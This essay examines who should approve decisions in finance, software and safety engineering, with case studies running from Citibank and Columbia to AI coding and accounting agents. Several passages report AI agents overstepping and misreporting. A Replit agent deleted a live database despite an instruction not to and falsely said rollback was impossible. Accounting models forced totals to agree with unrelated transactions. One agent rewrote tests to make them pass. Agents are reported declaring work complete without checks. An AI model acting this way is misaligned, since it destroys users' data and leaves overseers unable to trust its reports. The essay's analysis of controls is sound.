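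The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't give the amount. The staff expected the interest to go out, so the warning looked normal. Citibank found the error the next day, after the money had gone.

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a hierarchy stops more bad proposals because its screeners make mistakes independently. Citibank's three approvers all misunderstood the software in the same way, so the second and third approvals added almost no protection.

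The approvers also agreed to something different from what the system carried out. They correctly approved sending the interest and keeping the principal, but they also needed to see the total about to leave the bank. A screen showing $900 million instead of $7.8 million would probably have stopped any of them, as would an automatic block on payments far above the interest due. At the boiler maker, the finance manager should likewise approve the final amount and bank account in the payment system, not a spreadsheet that a clerk then copies.

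Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. In 2021 Furman ruled that they could, because Revlon owed them the money and they had no reason to suspect a mistake. An appeals court overturned the ruling on 8 September 2022 and ordered them to return the money, two years after Citibank began trying to reverse a payment that had taken a few minutes to approve.

### The case against checking everything first

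Adding approvals can do harm, although both failures could persuade a finance director to do it. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) show this in *The allocation of authority in organizations*, which describes an experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and about 600 procurement officers who bought supplies for public offices. Normally, the provincial accountant general's office had to check an officer's paperwork and approve payment beforehand.

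Bandiera and colleagues randomly divided the officers into four groups. The first got more autonomy, including more cash to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents that the accountant general's staff could demand. The second could earn bonuses for buying at good prices. The third got both changes, and the fourth carried on as before. The researchers compared prices for standard goods, such as paper and pens, and recorded their features in detail so that buying a worse pen wouldn't count as a saving.

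Autonomy alone cut prices by 9% without lowering quality. If the officers had mainly wanted to enrich themselves, weaker control should have raised prices. Bonuses had little effect on average.

Both effects depended on the monitor, the official who approved an officer's purchases. Autonomy cut prices more when the monitor tended to hold approvals back until the end of the financial year, while bonuses worked only when the monitor approved purchases promptly. A likely explanation is that suppliers charge more when they expect to wait months for payment. An officer can't bargain away that higher price, however large the bonus, but can avoid it by paying without the monitor's approval.

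Jensen and Meckling would move decisions up to reduce agency cost. But an approver in the accountant general's office is a delegate too, and may care more about avoiding blame than about what the government pays for pens. Moving a decision up to them replaces one agency cost with another. Bandiera and colleagues could measure this convincingly because they assigned autonomy at random.

VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the research, concludes that governments may do better with more autonomy and rigorous audits after the purchase. The results fit that conclusion, but they don't support giving one person control of every step of a payment. The officers got more freedom over fairly small purchases of ordinary goods, but they still had to document what they bought, and none of them gained the freedom Leeson had. The study measured prices and quality, so it provides little evidence about rare,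 very large frauds, which are unlikely to appear in a sample of purchases such as pens and paper.

A company's finance manager may also be a better monitor than an official in Punjab. Suppliers can refuse to deal with a firm that pays late, and the production director will complain if the pumps don't arrive. Still, the boiler maker should measure how long its approvals take. If it spends €1 million a year on tools and office supplies and autonomy would cut prices by the same 9%, it would save €90,000. The approvals would need to prevent at least that much fraud and waste to be worth keeping, even before counting staff time. The firm could give each workshop a card with a monthly limit and check the spending afterwards, while keeping all seven steps for an €18,000 order of pumps.

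### What AI agents do in finance, and how well

By 2026, companies were giving AI agents work from most stages of this process. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a system whose agents match invoices between companies in the same group, investigate differences between deliveries and invoices, and prepare accruals, which record a cost in the month it arises even if the invoice comes later. In much of this work, an agent proposes an entry or a correction and an accountant decides. An agent with the right permissions can also post the entry in the accounts itself or release a payment through the bank.

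Agents still make many mistakes in the harder parts of bookkeeping. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested nine AI models on 160 tasks in the accounts of ten invented companies. Accountants wrote the tasks, planted contradictions in the files, and listed what a correct answer to each task must contain, about 14 items on average. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got 56.4% of these items right. It scored 59.4% on reconciling accounts and 51.0% on accruals and similar schedules.

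Partly correct answers can be useful as drafts, but an accountant needs to know which part is wrong. Each model tried every task eight times. No model completed more than 21.5% of the tasks perfectly even once, and none completed more than 2.6% perfectly all eight times. Perfect completion is a strict standard, because an agent with an independent 95% chance of getting each of 14 items right would finish only about half of its tasks without an error. The tasks are also harder than matching an ordinary invoice to an order, so the results don't show how often agents get ordinary invoices wrong. Developers have released stronger models since the test in July 2026.

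Mistakes can also build up, because each month's accounts start from the previous month's balances. AccountingBench, published in 2025 by the accounting software company Penrose, tested models on closing a real software company's books month after month. The best ones stayed near a human accountant's figures at first, then drifted away as old errors carried forward. Some chose unrelated transactions to make the totals agree. A payments clerk hiding a theft would do much the same, and the remedy in both cases is to have someone else do the reconciliation.

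More recent tests suggest that the strongest agents now fail mostly at understanding the job. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, the best agent reached the right final figures in 59% of the harder tasks. Among Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, 85% of the wrong attempts came from misreading instructions or from poor professional judgement. Misreadings across all the agents included paying staff a full month's salary twice a month. The arithmetic in such a spreadsheet can be correct, so to find the mistake a reviewer has to know what the company wanted.

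Reviewing also takes time. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) found that agents helped finish audit tasks much faster than auditors did, but wrote too much about how they reached an answer and weren't clear enough about what the evidence showed. Searching for the conclusion then takes up some of the time the auditor saved. A long log is also a poor substitute for the short record of order, delivery note and approval behind the pump payment.

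### One login, several duties

Each of the seven people at the boiler maker has their own login, and the payment system stops the purchasing clerk from releasing money. An AI agent can end this separation of duties without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the firm first lets an agent read suppliers' emails and update their details. It works well, so the firm lets the agent match invoices, and later release payments below €5,000. Each permission seems reasonable by itself. But a criminal who emails a new bank account now needs to fool only the agent, which changes the account, matches a genuine invoice and sends the money.

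COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) warns about conflicts like this. Agents that route work between people can create them too, for example by sending an invoice for approval to the manager who ordered the goods. COSO recommends testing routing changes before they go live and checking afterwards where the work went.

The boiler maker could give each of the agent's tasks its own login with only the permissions it needs, and leave changes of bank account to the records clerk. The agent shouldn't borrow an employee's login, because the record would show that the purchasing clerk proposed a payment the clerk never saw. But separate logins don't provide separate judgement, so a model that proposes paying an invoice under one login and approves the payment under another may make the same mistake twice, as Citibank's staff did. The problem is worse when an agent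 works across several departments, because there may be no manager who knows all its permissions.

COSO also separates the right to configure an AI system from the right to approve its output. In its example, an agent compares accounts and posts an entry automatically only if its confidence in the match is above a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and someone must check a sample of entries afterwards.

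Changing the threshold can be a larger decision than any single approval, though it may look like a technical adjustment. If a lower threshold lets 300 more invoices through each month without review, and they average €2,000, whoever changed it has in effect approved €600,000 a month. At the boiler maker, that's 12 times what the finance manager may approve alone.

### What the guidance requires

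COSO applies its existing five components and 17 principles to generative AI, and advises companies to treat an AI system's output as a claim that needs evidence. The amount of evidence depends on how management uses the output. If an agent matches entries to their documents and a manager approves them using only the agent's output, management is relying on the agent. COSO then expects the company to record the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it samples the results, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. If an accountant redoes the matching for all or a sample of the entries, the company may need less evidence about the agent.

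A company that redoes all of an agent's work loses most of what the agent saves, but one that relies on the agent must be able to prove, perhaps a year later, how a particular version behaved. Checking a sample is a sensible compromise for small, routine entries, but it's less convincing for rare, large ones, which a sample can easily miss. COSO's guidance is voluntary, but auditors already know the framework behind it, so it will probably influence what they ask for.

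Audit regulators have written mostly about auditors' own use of AI. The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance in June 2025 on documenting AI tools in audits. It also found that the largest audit firms weren't formally measuring how their automated tools affected the quality of their work. So a finance office can't assume that its outside auditor has already worked out how to test an agent.

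On 17 April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their detailed 2011 guidance on models, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, describes the new guidance, which covers testing and validating models and assigning responsibility for them. The guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. It isn't binding, and the supervisors expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

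A bank that still cites SR 11-7 as the rule for its payment agent is therefore relying on withdrawn guidance, and the replacement doesn't cover the agent. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that this leaves bankers to work out for themselves what risks agents pose. The supervisors said in April that they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents. A listed bank's duties under section 404 still apply, whether a clerk or an agent posts the entry.

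## Which product decisions can a team take alone?

The boiler maker's app team can redesign the heating schedule screen and release it the same afternoon, once a second developer has approved the code. The finance office wouldn't pay out €18,000 that quickly with only a second person's approval. The team has this freedom mainly because it can restore the old screen within hours, and partly because nobody at the firm, including the product director, knows beforehand whether customers will like the new one.

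Companies that test their ideas on customers find that many of those ideas don't work. Kohavi and colleagues reported in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (2009) that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. If the director can't tell beforehand which ideas will work, asking for approval adds delay without much accuracy. The firm learns more by showing the new screen to some households and counting how many finish setting a schedule.

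Other product choices affect the whole firm. The app team can't replace the customer database by itself, because the repair engineers' booking system reads from it. It also can't start recording the times when customers are out, because the whole firm would be responsible for a leak, which can't be undone. The same applies to changing the firm's name or logo, which are already on boilers in customers' kitchens, and to signing a five-year computing contract, which would cost the same even if the app failed. A small group of senior managers therefore approves decisions about architecture, data, brand and large spending. Anything that could affect the burner also needs independent safety approval.

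### Amazon's one-way and two-way doors

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, gave the best-known version of this rule in the company's letter to shareholders for 2015. He called decisions that are hard to reverse "one-way doors" and said companies should make them slowly, after wide consultation. He said most decisions are "two-way doors", which can be reversed, and that individuals or small groups with good judgement should make them quickly. He worried that large companies come to use the slow process for both kinds and so stop experimenting. A footnote adds that companies that habitually make irreversible decisions quickly go out of business before they become large.

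In Amazon's shareholder letter for 2016, Jeff Bezos wrote that people should make most decisions with about 70% of the information they would like to have. He also described a production that he doubted but the Amazon Studios team wanted to make. He told them to go ahead without requiring them to convince him first. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Bezos kept formal authority and gave the team real authority.

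These letters are a successful founder's advice, not a test of whether the rule works. The two doors are also the ends of a scale, because a decision can become harder to undo over time. The boiler maker could easily reverse a price cut on the app's paid features on the first day, but after a year customers would see the reversal as a price rise. Teams also have a reason to call their own decisions reversible, since that spares them a meeting. The senior managers therefore keep the list of what counts as irreversible, and the teams apply it.

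### Stage gates and strong project managers

A new boiler involves more decisions that are hard to reverse than a new screen does, because the factory has to buy moulds and machines that fit only that design. Manufacturers often handle this with stage gates, which the management scholar Robert Cooper described in *Stage-Gate Systems* (1990). A project goes through stages such as a quick assessment, a detailed business case, development, testing and launch. At a gate before each stage, senior managers from several functions compare the team's results with criteria they set in advance, then continue the project, stop it, pause it or send it back for more work. Between gates, the team decides how to do the work.

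Gates save money when the early stages are cheap. Suppose the boiler maker has ten ideas for new boilers, and each would cost €40,000 to study, €600,000 to develop and €5 million to put into production. If the gates stop four ideas after the study and three more after development, the firm spends €19 million instead of the €56.4 million it would take to put all ten into production.

This result is good only if the managers stop the right seven. Fixed criteria can favour products that resemble earlier ones, because the team can forecast their sales more reliably. In a survey reported in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, Sethi and Iqbal (2008) found that strict gates made projects less flexible and teams slower to learn, which hurt sales of novel products.

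Someone also has to settle daily arguments between departments, such as whether a quieter fan is worth a larger casing. For *Product Development Performance* (1991), Clark and Fujimoto studied 29 projects at 20 car makers in Japan, the United States and Europe. At some firms, a "lightweight" project manager kept the schedule and passed messages between department heads. At others, a "heavyweight" manager was responsible for the car's overall concept, dealt directly with customers and working engineers, and could usually get a department to change its design. Projects with heavyweight managers tended to take less time and fewer engineering hours, and to produce better cars.

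The engineers usually still reported to their departments, so a heavyweight manager relied heavily on authority earned through rank and experience. This arrangement moves decisions to one person in charge of the car, up from the departments and down from top management. With only 29 projects, Clark and Fujimoto couldn't fully separate the effect of strong managers from other things good car makers did. Many of the strong managers worked at Japanese firms, which also had unusually capable suppliers.

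### How to make a risky change reversible

A team can safely decide more alone if engineers make its changes easier to undo. Suppose a good change to the app gains the boiler maker €2,000 and a bad one loses it €5,000, so the ratio of loss to gain is 2.5. For Sah and Stiglitz's two screeners, the threshold is about 0.76 when good and bad proposals are equally common, so the firm should require a second approval. If the team learns to catch and undo bad changes after they have cost only €500, the ratio falls to 0.25 and one approval is enough.

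Modular design helps by dividing a product into parts that interact only through agreed connections. The team can then rewrite the code behind the schedule screen without disturbing the booking system, and release each change separately. If each of ten changes has a 5% chance of a serious fault, releasing them together gives about a 40% chance that the team must withdraw all ten. Someone still has to decide how the parts connect. Baldwin and Clark (2000) call these shared decisions "design rules". By centralising these few decisions, the firm gives teams freedom over their own parts.

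Automated tests run the program on many cases whenever someone proposes a change, and can block the change if a result is wrong. They are preventive controls that work without an approver, like the refund limit in the payment system. They catch only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to test for.

Gradual release limits the damage from faults that tests miss. Suppose 200,000 households use the app, and a fault costs €2 per household in calls to customer service before the team notices it. Releasing the change to everyone would cost €400,000, but releasing it to 1% of households first would cost €4,000. Gradual release works badly for rare faults, because a fault that affects one household in 10,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing among the first 2,000.

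Rollback restores the previous version of a program but may not repair the damage the new one caused. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, and many needed repair by hand because they couldn't start properly and receive the correction. The boiler maker would have the same problem if an update cut its boilers off from the internet, so it requires senior approval for changes to the software inside the boiler, even those unrelated to safety.

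### Does approval from outside the team help?

Many companies require a manager or committee outside the team to approve every software release. DORA, a research group now part of Google, has studied whether this helps. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports results from about 23,000 survey responses collected between 2014 and 2017. Respondents said whether an outside body approved all their changes, only high-risk changes needed approval, colleagues reviewed changes, or there was no approval process. They also reported how often they released software, how long a change took to reach customers, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of changes caused failures.

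Teams that needed outside approval for every change did worse on the first three measures, and their changes failed about as often as other teams'. Teams that used peer review or had no approval process performed better. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes was not clearly related to performance. DORA's 2019 report, based on about 1,000 respondents, found that respondents with a heavy approval process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

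The survey relies on volunteers' estimates of their own performance. A company whose releases often fail may set up an approval committee in response, so committees could be associated with poor performance without causing it. A committee might even have brought an unusually high failure rate down to the average, and the survey would not show that benefit. The link with delay is easier to believe, since waiting for a committee takes time. It also fits the Punjab experiment, where procurement officers with more autonomy got lower prices.

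The survey is better evidence against outside approval of ordinary changes than against outside approval of rare, dangerous ones, because a disaster once in ten years would hardly change a team's usual failure rate.

### How many changes AI agents now make

Proposing a change takes much less effort with agents. By Microsoft's count, GitHub's Copilot agent wrote 878 of the 6,181 pull requests (proposals to change the code) for the main code behind Microsoft's .NET software platform between May 2025 and March 2026. A person with authority over the project had to ask for each of the agent's proposals. People accepted 68% of the agent's proposals that they had decided on, and 87% of those from Microsoft's staff. They later reversed 0.6% of the agent's accepted changes and 0.8% of everyone else's, a difference too small to mean much.

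These figures can help a team choose which tasks to give the agent, but they don't compare its skill with people's, because its tasks were generally more narrowly defined. People accepted 85% of its proposals to remove obsolete code but only 55% of those to make the program faster, which often need more judgement. One rejected proposal was also useful. The agent changed how the software handled certain search patterns, as requested in an issue, and had to rewrite existing tests to make them pass. The reviewer saw from those tests that the old behaviour was deliberate and closed the request.

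Other teams have gone much further. OpenAI described a project in which three engineers directing agents merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months and ended up with about a million lines of code. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) reports that nine Microsoft engineers merged 1,211 pull requests on 21 October 2026, which is about 135 each, or one every three and a half minutes of an eight-hour day.

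Nobody can study changes at that speed, so automated checks and reviewing agents examined every one. The engineers wrote the specifications, set limits on architecture and security, and concentrated on riskier changes and on cases where the reviewers disagreed. They had moved much of their control from approving individual changes to deciding which checks a change must pass. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a similar division in more ordinary use, where people made about 70% of decisions about what to do and the agent made about 80% of those about how to do it.

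### Who decided what in two large rewrites

The decision to rewrite a large program in another programming language used to be nearly irreversible. The old program keeps gaining features while the team copies it, so a rewrite estimated at nine months can take more than two years, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, the tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He wanted to move its 535,000 lines to Rust because it prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. At the peak, about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once, and the job cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Anthropic owns Bun, so Sumner has an interest in the result.

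Sumner decided to attempt the rewrite, do it all at once and copy the old structure closely. The agents tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for faults. The reviewing agents saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, which made them less likely to repeat the writer's mistakes. But all the agents were copies of the same model, so they were less independent than the people who separately propose and approve a payment. When agents began to interfere with each other's files, Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid the commands that caused it.

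The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which made more than a million checks on each of three operating systems. Sumner confirmed that the tests had really run, tried the program and merged the code, but was not yet confident enough to release it as a numbered version. The team therefore adopted the new code before moving all its users to it.

The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction was inside a check meant only for debugging, so Rust removed it from the released program. The debugging version worked, so testing it would not have revealed the fault.

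GitHub took a slower route with the program that runs Copilot's sessions and tools. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer, Stephen Toub, drove most of the move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. Toub put the AI cost at about $120,000 and his own time at three weeks. The team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases as it did so. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports 128 pull requests, which works out at an average of more than 6,000 lines each.

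Toub's colleagues reviewed the work, but nobody read all of it, according to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. At 500 lines an hour, that would have taken one person 40 working weeks. The people and agents divided the decisions roughly like this:

| Decision | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Move to Rust | Sumner | The team |
| Divide up the work | Sumner, all at once | The team, one component at a time |
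| Write the code | Agents | Mostly agents |
| Check the code | Agents and tests, with Sumner reading a lot of it | Tests and colleagues |
| Accept the result | Sumner, in one large merge | The team, in 128 pull requests |
| Release it | The team, after further checks | The team, throughout the project |

GitHub's approach gave people more chances to stop, because they could fix a faulty component before the next one arrived. Bun relied more on its tests. Both projects copied an old program, which, as Engineer's Codex points out, acts as a specification for the new one. A team designing a new heating screen has no such specification, so it can't delegate the decision about what the screen should do in the same way.

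### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a service for writing and running programs. The agent deleted the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without permission. It also wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the service would automatically keep live databases separate from development databases.

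Lemkin's instruction depended on the agent following it, whereas keeping the databases separate prevents the agent from deleting live data during development even if it ignores instructions. The backup also mattered because it made the deletion reversible, although the agent's report suggested it wasn't.

Amazon's cloud business had a similar accident in December 2025. Its coding tool, Kiro, took down and replaced part of a live system (Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*). Customers could not use a cost calculator for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Amazon blamed user error and a misconfiguration. It called the December incidents "extremely limited" and said one had affected a single service in parts of mainland China (PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight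 over AI code*).

In March 2026, Amazon's online shop went down for nearly six hours. An internal briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a series of incidents and described safeguards for new uses of AI as not yet fully established, as Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

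Amazon called its review of the outages part of normal business. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, the company said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer acted on inaccurate advice, not because AI wrote faulty code. Outsiders would need the incident records to judge how much AI contributed.

Senior approval could catch faults that a junior engineer wouldn't recognise, but Amazon could have prevented the December accident more directly by denying Kiro permission to remove a live system. The reported rule also decides which changes need approval by how engineers made them, although how hard a change is to undo matters more. If agents help with nearly every change, senior engineers will have to approve nearly everything their junior colleagues write, including spelling corrections. They may then have less time to review changes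 that could take the shop offline.

### Is review now the bottleneck?

Review became a problem on .NET after one engineer used a phone to start nine pull requests during a flight. Microsoft estimates that each needed 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so a few hours of one person's spare time created about five to nine hours of work for colleagues. A week later, three were still open, partly because reviewers hadn't reached them. When the software entrepreneur Danjou moved a program to an unfamiliar language, an AI agent could have written the code in a few days, but reviewing it stretched the work to between three weeks and a month.

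These are individual cases, but they point to the same cause. An agent can produce more code in an hour, but its colleagues don't read any faster. Reviewers also can't rely on an agent's report that it has finished. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 real coding sessions and estimated that 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit. The sample is small, and the plausible range is 17% to 36%. Of the tasks that agents marked as complete after editing, 58% had no check in between.

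Agents can take over some code review. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that 71% of Copilot's reviews give developers something to act on. That figure doesn't measure how many faults the reviews miss, so a team can't use it to decide whether to stop doing its own reviews.

Suppose the boiler maker's four app developers can each review ten changes a week, and agents raise the number of proposals from 30 a week to 60. The queue then grows by 20 changes a week and reaches 200 after ten weeks, which is five weeks of reviewing. The developers could ask for fewer changes or read each one less carefully. They could also let automated tests approve changes to wording and layout that can be withdrawn within minutes. If those are half of the proposals, the developers have 30 a week left to review, which they have time to read properly. The release system should sort changes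 by which files they touch, because an agent that classified its own work could get a database change approved by labelling it as layout.

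## Why does safety engineering centralise approval and let anyone stop the work?

A burn from an overheated boiler can't be undone, unlike a bad screen in the boiler maker's app, which the app team can replace the same day. A change to the cut-off therefore needs approval from an independent technical authority, an office outside the project with its own budget and reporting line, before it goes to the notified body. But any technician can stop a test of the cut-off without asking anyone.

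Both rules follow from the consequences of a mistake. Suppose 50 people work on the cut-off, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous design to be safe. If any one of them could approve it, there would be about a 39% chance that somebody would. Suppose also that each of the 50 wrongly stops the work in one shift out of 1,000. A false alarm then interrupts about one shift in 20, which is annoying but tolerable. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, work that anyone can stop is a hierarchy of 50 people, because it continues only if none of them objects.

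A stop can be worthwhile even when the person who calls it is probably wrong. If halting the boiler factory for two hours costs €12,000, and replacing a faulty cut-off in customers' homes would cost €2 million, stopping pays whenever the chance of a real fault is above 0.6%. Counting injuries would lower that threshold. Few people would stop a production line for such a small chance of a fault without encouragement, so the firm has to tell its workers that it expects most stops to be false alarms.

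An engineer who wants approval must also show that the design is safe, while a technician needs only a reasonable doubt to stop a test. But the right to stop works only if stopping is safe. A burner can't overheat once it is off, but a pilot can't stop in mid-air and a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down.

### How independent does the approver have to be?

A separate office for every decision would be slow and expensive, so safety standards require more independence as the hazard grows. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how reliably a system must work. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* explains that the person who assesses the system's safety may have to come from outside the work, the department or the organisation. At SIL 1 an independent person is enough, but at SIL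 4 the assessor must belong to an independent organisation. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the choice depends on factors such as how new the design is.

A firm's own staff can serve as the independent organisation if their management and resources are separate from those of the developers, according to a note in the standard quoted by Omron, which makes industrial controls. The boiler maker's office would fail this test if the product director could cut its budget. Intertek (2026), a certification company, warns that firms that consider independence late may face delays while they arrange it. Intertek sells independent assessments, but the warning is plausible because an outside assessor may ask for tests that the firm should have run a year earlier.

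ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, has four levels, A to D. It doesn't require a safety assessment at level A and recommends one at level B, by someone other than the author of the work. At level C the assessor must come from outside the team. At level D the assessor must also be independent of the team's department in management, resources and the authority to release the product.

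Aircraft software follows DO-178C, which lists objectives that developers must meet, such as checking that the code does what the requirements ask. A developer must get someone else to verify some of these. Rapita Systems, a supplier of software testing tools, gives these counts for the three most dangerous levels:

| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Share |
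|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | 46% |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | 30% |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | 13% |

Other publishers' counts of the objectives needing independence differ slightly. From A to C, the total number of objectives falls by only an eighth, but the number needing independence falls by three-quarters, so developers of less dangerous software do most of the same work with far fewer independent checks. The independence requirement is also weaker here than in IEC 61508, because a colleague at the next desk can verify the code as long as they didn't write it.

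In its guidance *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) accepts DO-178C as a way to show that software meets the rules. A developer should satisfy every objective for the software's assigned level.

All three standards depend on someone first classifying the hazard correctly. A team that underestimates the danger of its own design also reduces the scrutiny the design gets. ISO 26262 deals with this by requiring its most independent kind of reviewer for every hazard analysis, whatever the resulting level.

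### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Foam had hit shuttles before, and over 22 years NASA's managers had come to regard these strikes as a maintenance problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam strike. The shuttle programme was responsible for schedule and cost, but it also set the technical requirements and decided when to waive them. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

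NASA's safety staff depended for their funding on the managers they were supposed to check, because the programme chose how much of their work to buy. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and was expected to independently assess work they had directed themselves. Barings had made the same mistake when it put Nick Leeson in charge of both trading and the back office that settled his trades.

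While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the crew was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The accident investigation board said a safe organisation would do the reverse and require proof that the shuttle was unharmed. The engineers estimated the damage with a computer model, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris the model was designed for. Safety staff attended the meetings but said little.

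The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would maintain the technical standards and be the only office that could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for Flightglobal.

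NASA had tried something similar after the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. A presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters, but the safety staff at its other centres still got most of their money from the programmes they oversaw. Government auditors pointed this out in 1990, and the arrangement was still in place when Columbia was lost.

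The board based its recommendation partly on three organisations with better records. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which keeps technical authority and funding separate from programme management, had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. If accidents happened on average once in 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of such a record would be about 0.4%. The Navy's submarine safety programme has a similar separation, and its managers can't change a safety requirement without approval from both the office that owns it and the office that checks compliance.

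The third was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that independently verifies US Air Force rockets before launch. These rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The gap may partly reflect differences between the rockets, since the two groups may not have been equally new or difficult to build. The Navy's programmes also had intensive training and fairly secure budgets, so we can't tell from their records how much the separate authority contributed. The Columbia accident is better evidence for the recommendation, because investigators could trace how particular warnings failed to reach the people making the decisions.

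An independent office may still have little influence if it knows less than the programme. The board noted that in safety meetings the programme almost always had more information and analytical capacity than the safety staff, who could either accept its conclusions or argue against them without data of their own. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such an office would have formal authority but hardly any real authority. The boiler maker's office therefore needs its own engineers and a burner to test, as well as the right to refuse.

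### The 737 MAX

US law gives the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), rather than the manufacturer, the authority to approve aircraft designs. But the FAA can delegate much of the work behind each approval to the manufacturer's employees, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX.

Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case a faulty sensor misread the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had allowed MCAS to act on a single sensor and expected pilots to cope with any malfunction, even though most of them didn't know MCAS existed.

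The FAA has delegated such work for more than 50 years, mainly because it has few staff and the manufacturers' engineers know their own products. It used to appoint individual engineers at the manufacturers, and each engineer dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. Under a system it introduced between 2005 and 2009, Boeing selected and managed the employees who acted for the FAA, and Boeing's managers passed those employees' questions on to the agency.

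The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the FAA delegated certification work to Boeing. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA's Boeing office had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to oversee some 1,500 Boeing employees. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

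The committee's staff found four occasions on which these employees knew something important that didn't reach the FAA:

- In 2013, one approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training.
- In 2016, one asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made small adjustments and decided that MCAS broke no requirement.
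- Between 2015 and 2018, several knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic.
- In 2017, one knew that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors didn't work on most of the aircraft.

At least for the simulator test, no rule required anyone to tell the FAA. The employees checked whether the aircraft complied with the regulations, but the FAA also needed to hear about their doubts. Jensen and Meckling's case for delegating is weak here, since someone could have sent the result in a single email.

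Democratic staff wrote the report, and they chose the four cases with hindsight. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical. The experts it interviewed thought that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft, rather than a new version of the 737, wouldn't have made it safer. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while the FAA was delegating heavily, so delegation can coexist with a very good safety record.

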